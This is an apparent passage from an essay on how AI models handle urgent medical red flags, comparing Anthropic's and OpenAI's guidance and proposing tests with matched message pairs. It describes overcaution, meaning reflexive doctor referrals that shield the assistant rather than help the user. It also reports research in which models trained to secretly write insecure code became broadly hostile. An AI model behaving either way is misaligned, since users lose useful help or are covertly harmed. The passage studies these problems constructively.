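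The strongest red flags meet at least the first two conditions. Missing cauda equina syndrome can leave someone permanently incontinent, and the studies of anchoring suggest that models can identify a red flag without changing their advice. The third condition fits less well because patients who play down their symptoms are not trying to manipulate anyone, though the effect on the model can be similar. By Anthropic's criteria, there is a good case for a short list of binding rules covering the strongest red flags, but a much weaker case for including night pain or being over 50.

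The constitution already says that Claude should by default point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever instructions a business using Claude has given. This protects someone who mentions chest pain to an airline's booking assistant. It helps less when a patient's life is at risk but they seem to have indigestion, because Claude must first judge that the risk exists. Anthropic does not say how probable the risk must be for the commitment to apply.

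Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for the whole group. This guidance is mainly about people who might misuse an answer, but it also works for symptoms. On the figures used earlier, four of every 1,000 women who describe headaches that are worst on waking would have a tumour. Claude would have to find one reply that serves all 1,000, just as a threshold sets one response for everyone with the same symptoms.

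The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, give comparable guidance, also without setting a threshold for escalating. Under this guidance, models should offer safety advice and encourage people to seek immediate help when someone is in imminent danger. For medical questions, they should give useful information, including possible diagnoses and next steps, keep any disclaimer short, and suggest a professional where appropriate. When a request is unclear, they should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of answering another question.

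OpenAI scores health replies with detailed rubrics, but it also teaches the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples, hoping to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. Anthropic prefers judgement but keeps some firm commitments, so the two companies' approaches are closer than the contrast between rubrics and principles suggests.

### Can a narrow rule change the whole model?

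Anthropic also objects to some rules because it believes that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this is not in the user's interest. Claude trained on this rule might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to, and then behave that way elsewhere.

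There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of change by training models on bad medical advice.

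Anthropic's worry extends beyond what these experiments tested. The training examples showed an assistant secretly harming its users, whereas a needless suggestion to see a doctor is at worst unhelpful. Experiments with insecure code can't establish whether training on such suggestions would make a model slightly more evasive or have no effect beyond health questions.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent reason for a behaviour therefore seems to affect what a model learns from it. If this holds for medical advice, a developer could reduce the risk by including the reason for each escalation in the training examples ("new numbness there can mean that something is pressing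 on the nerves") and adding many cases where the right reply is that no doctor is needed.

The rule in Anthropic's example is also particularly bad because its trigger is a topic. Most people who discuss their feelings don't need professional help, so training on the rule would repeatedly have the model give advice that doesn't help the user. A rule about back pain with saddle numbness and an inability to pass urine applies to very few people, and nearly all of them should go to hospital. The likelihood ratio used to justify a rule is therefore also a rough guide to whether the rule is safe to train. A rule based on a weak flag wastes appointments and trains the model on many examples of pointless caution.

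Tests can create the same problem if they contain only emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI in mental health had focused on emergency scenarios. A developer who trained a model to do well on those alone would reward referral almost every time. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, where a good listener often has no reason to mention a professional.

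Researchers could test Anthropic's worry by training one copy of a model to recommend seeing a doctor for every symptom, and another to do so only for symptoms that justify it, and to explain why. They would then ask both copies about tax, cooking and relationships, and check whether the first was more evasive or less willing to admit its mistakes than the second.

### Knowing a guideline and following it

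Models often fail to follow guideline recommendations that they can identify. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a multi-turn conversation for each. In one task, a model had to identify the recommendation that had been applied in a conversation. In another, it had to continue the conversation, and a language model judged whether it followed the recommendation.

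The eight models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. Models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. For example, GPT-5 and a small Llama 3 model both identified 79% of the recommendations, but GPT-5 followed 63% and the Llama model followed 22%.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because recognising a recommendation in front of you is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The recommendations covered all of medicine, and few concerned when to seek urgent care. All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

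Medical training has not reliably closed the gap. Baichuan-M2, one of the eight models, was trained with rubric-based rewards and simulated patients. It followed 49% of the recommendations, compared with 46% for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on cancer guidelines, and all the specialised medical models did poorly. Li and colleagues suspect that these models, mostly built on older general ones, had medical knowledge but were weak at reasoning and following instructions.

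A model can also follow a guideline without helping the patient much. ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient mentioned underlying medical conditions, but only after advice about fluids and toast. A rubric that gives points for mentioning urgent care would reward that reply as much as one that started with the warning. GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench replies average 1,760 characters, or about 300 words, so a warning at the end is easy to miss.

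Some newer rubrics score how clearly a reply delivers urgent advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, grades emergency advice on whether it is urgent and concise, without long explanations that could distract the user. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* gives 2 out of 5 to a reply that recognises something serious but does not recommend the right escalation, and gives 5 only if the advice is timely, prominent and unambiguous. A developer could train for this by giving full reward only when the first sentence of the reply tells the patient where to go and how soon.

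### Telling a rule from a habit

After training, a developer can use matched cases, like those proposed earlier for triage tests, to check whether the model has learned to respond to red flags or just mentions doctors more often. The pairs below all concern someone with back pain.

| What differs between the messages | Model that learned the rule | Model that learned to disclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The user has new saddle numbness and cannot pass urine, or has neither | Sends only the first user to hospital | Tells both to see a doctor |
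| The user writes "saddle numbness", or "I can't feel the toilet paper" | Gives both the same urgent advice | Gives a stronger warning for the medical term |
| The user reports numbness, or mentions it only to say there is none | Escalates only for the first | Warns both about numbness |
| The user has not seen a doctor, or had a clear scan for the same symptoms this morning | Tells the second what change should bring them back | Repeats the same referral |
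| The user is near a hospital, or on a boat two days from port | Helps the second get medical advice by radio and explains what to do meanwhile | Tells both to go to hospital |

The last two pairs are the most relevant to Anthropic's worry. In both, repeating the standard referral would protect the assistant from blame but hardly help the user.

A likelihood ratio can summarize the results, with the assistant's advice as the finding. Suppose one assistant recommends urgent care in 97% of messages with a red flag and 95% of otherwise identical messages without one. The ratio is 1.02, so the user learns almost nothing from its advice. Another assistant recommends urgent care in 94% of messages with a red flag and 20% of those without, a ratio of 4.7. It misses slightly more emergencies, but a user has reason to take its advice seriously.

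Developers should run the pairs before and after training. If urgent advice rises from 60% to 95% for messages with a red flag, and from 20% to 25% for messages without one, the model has mostly learned the distinction. If the rate for messages without a red flag rises to 85% instead, the training has mainly taught the model to refer people. Some of the pairs should use red flags that never appeared in training. A model that handles only the red flags it was trained on has memorised a list, and will need new training whenever clinicians add to it.
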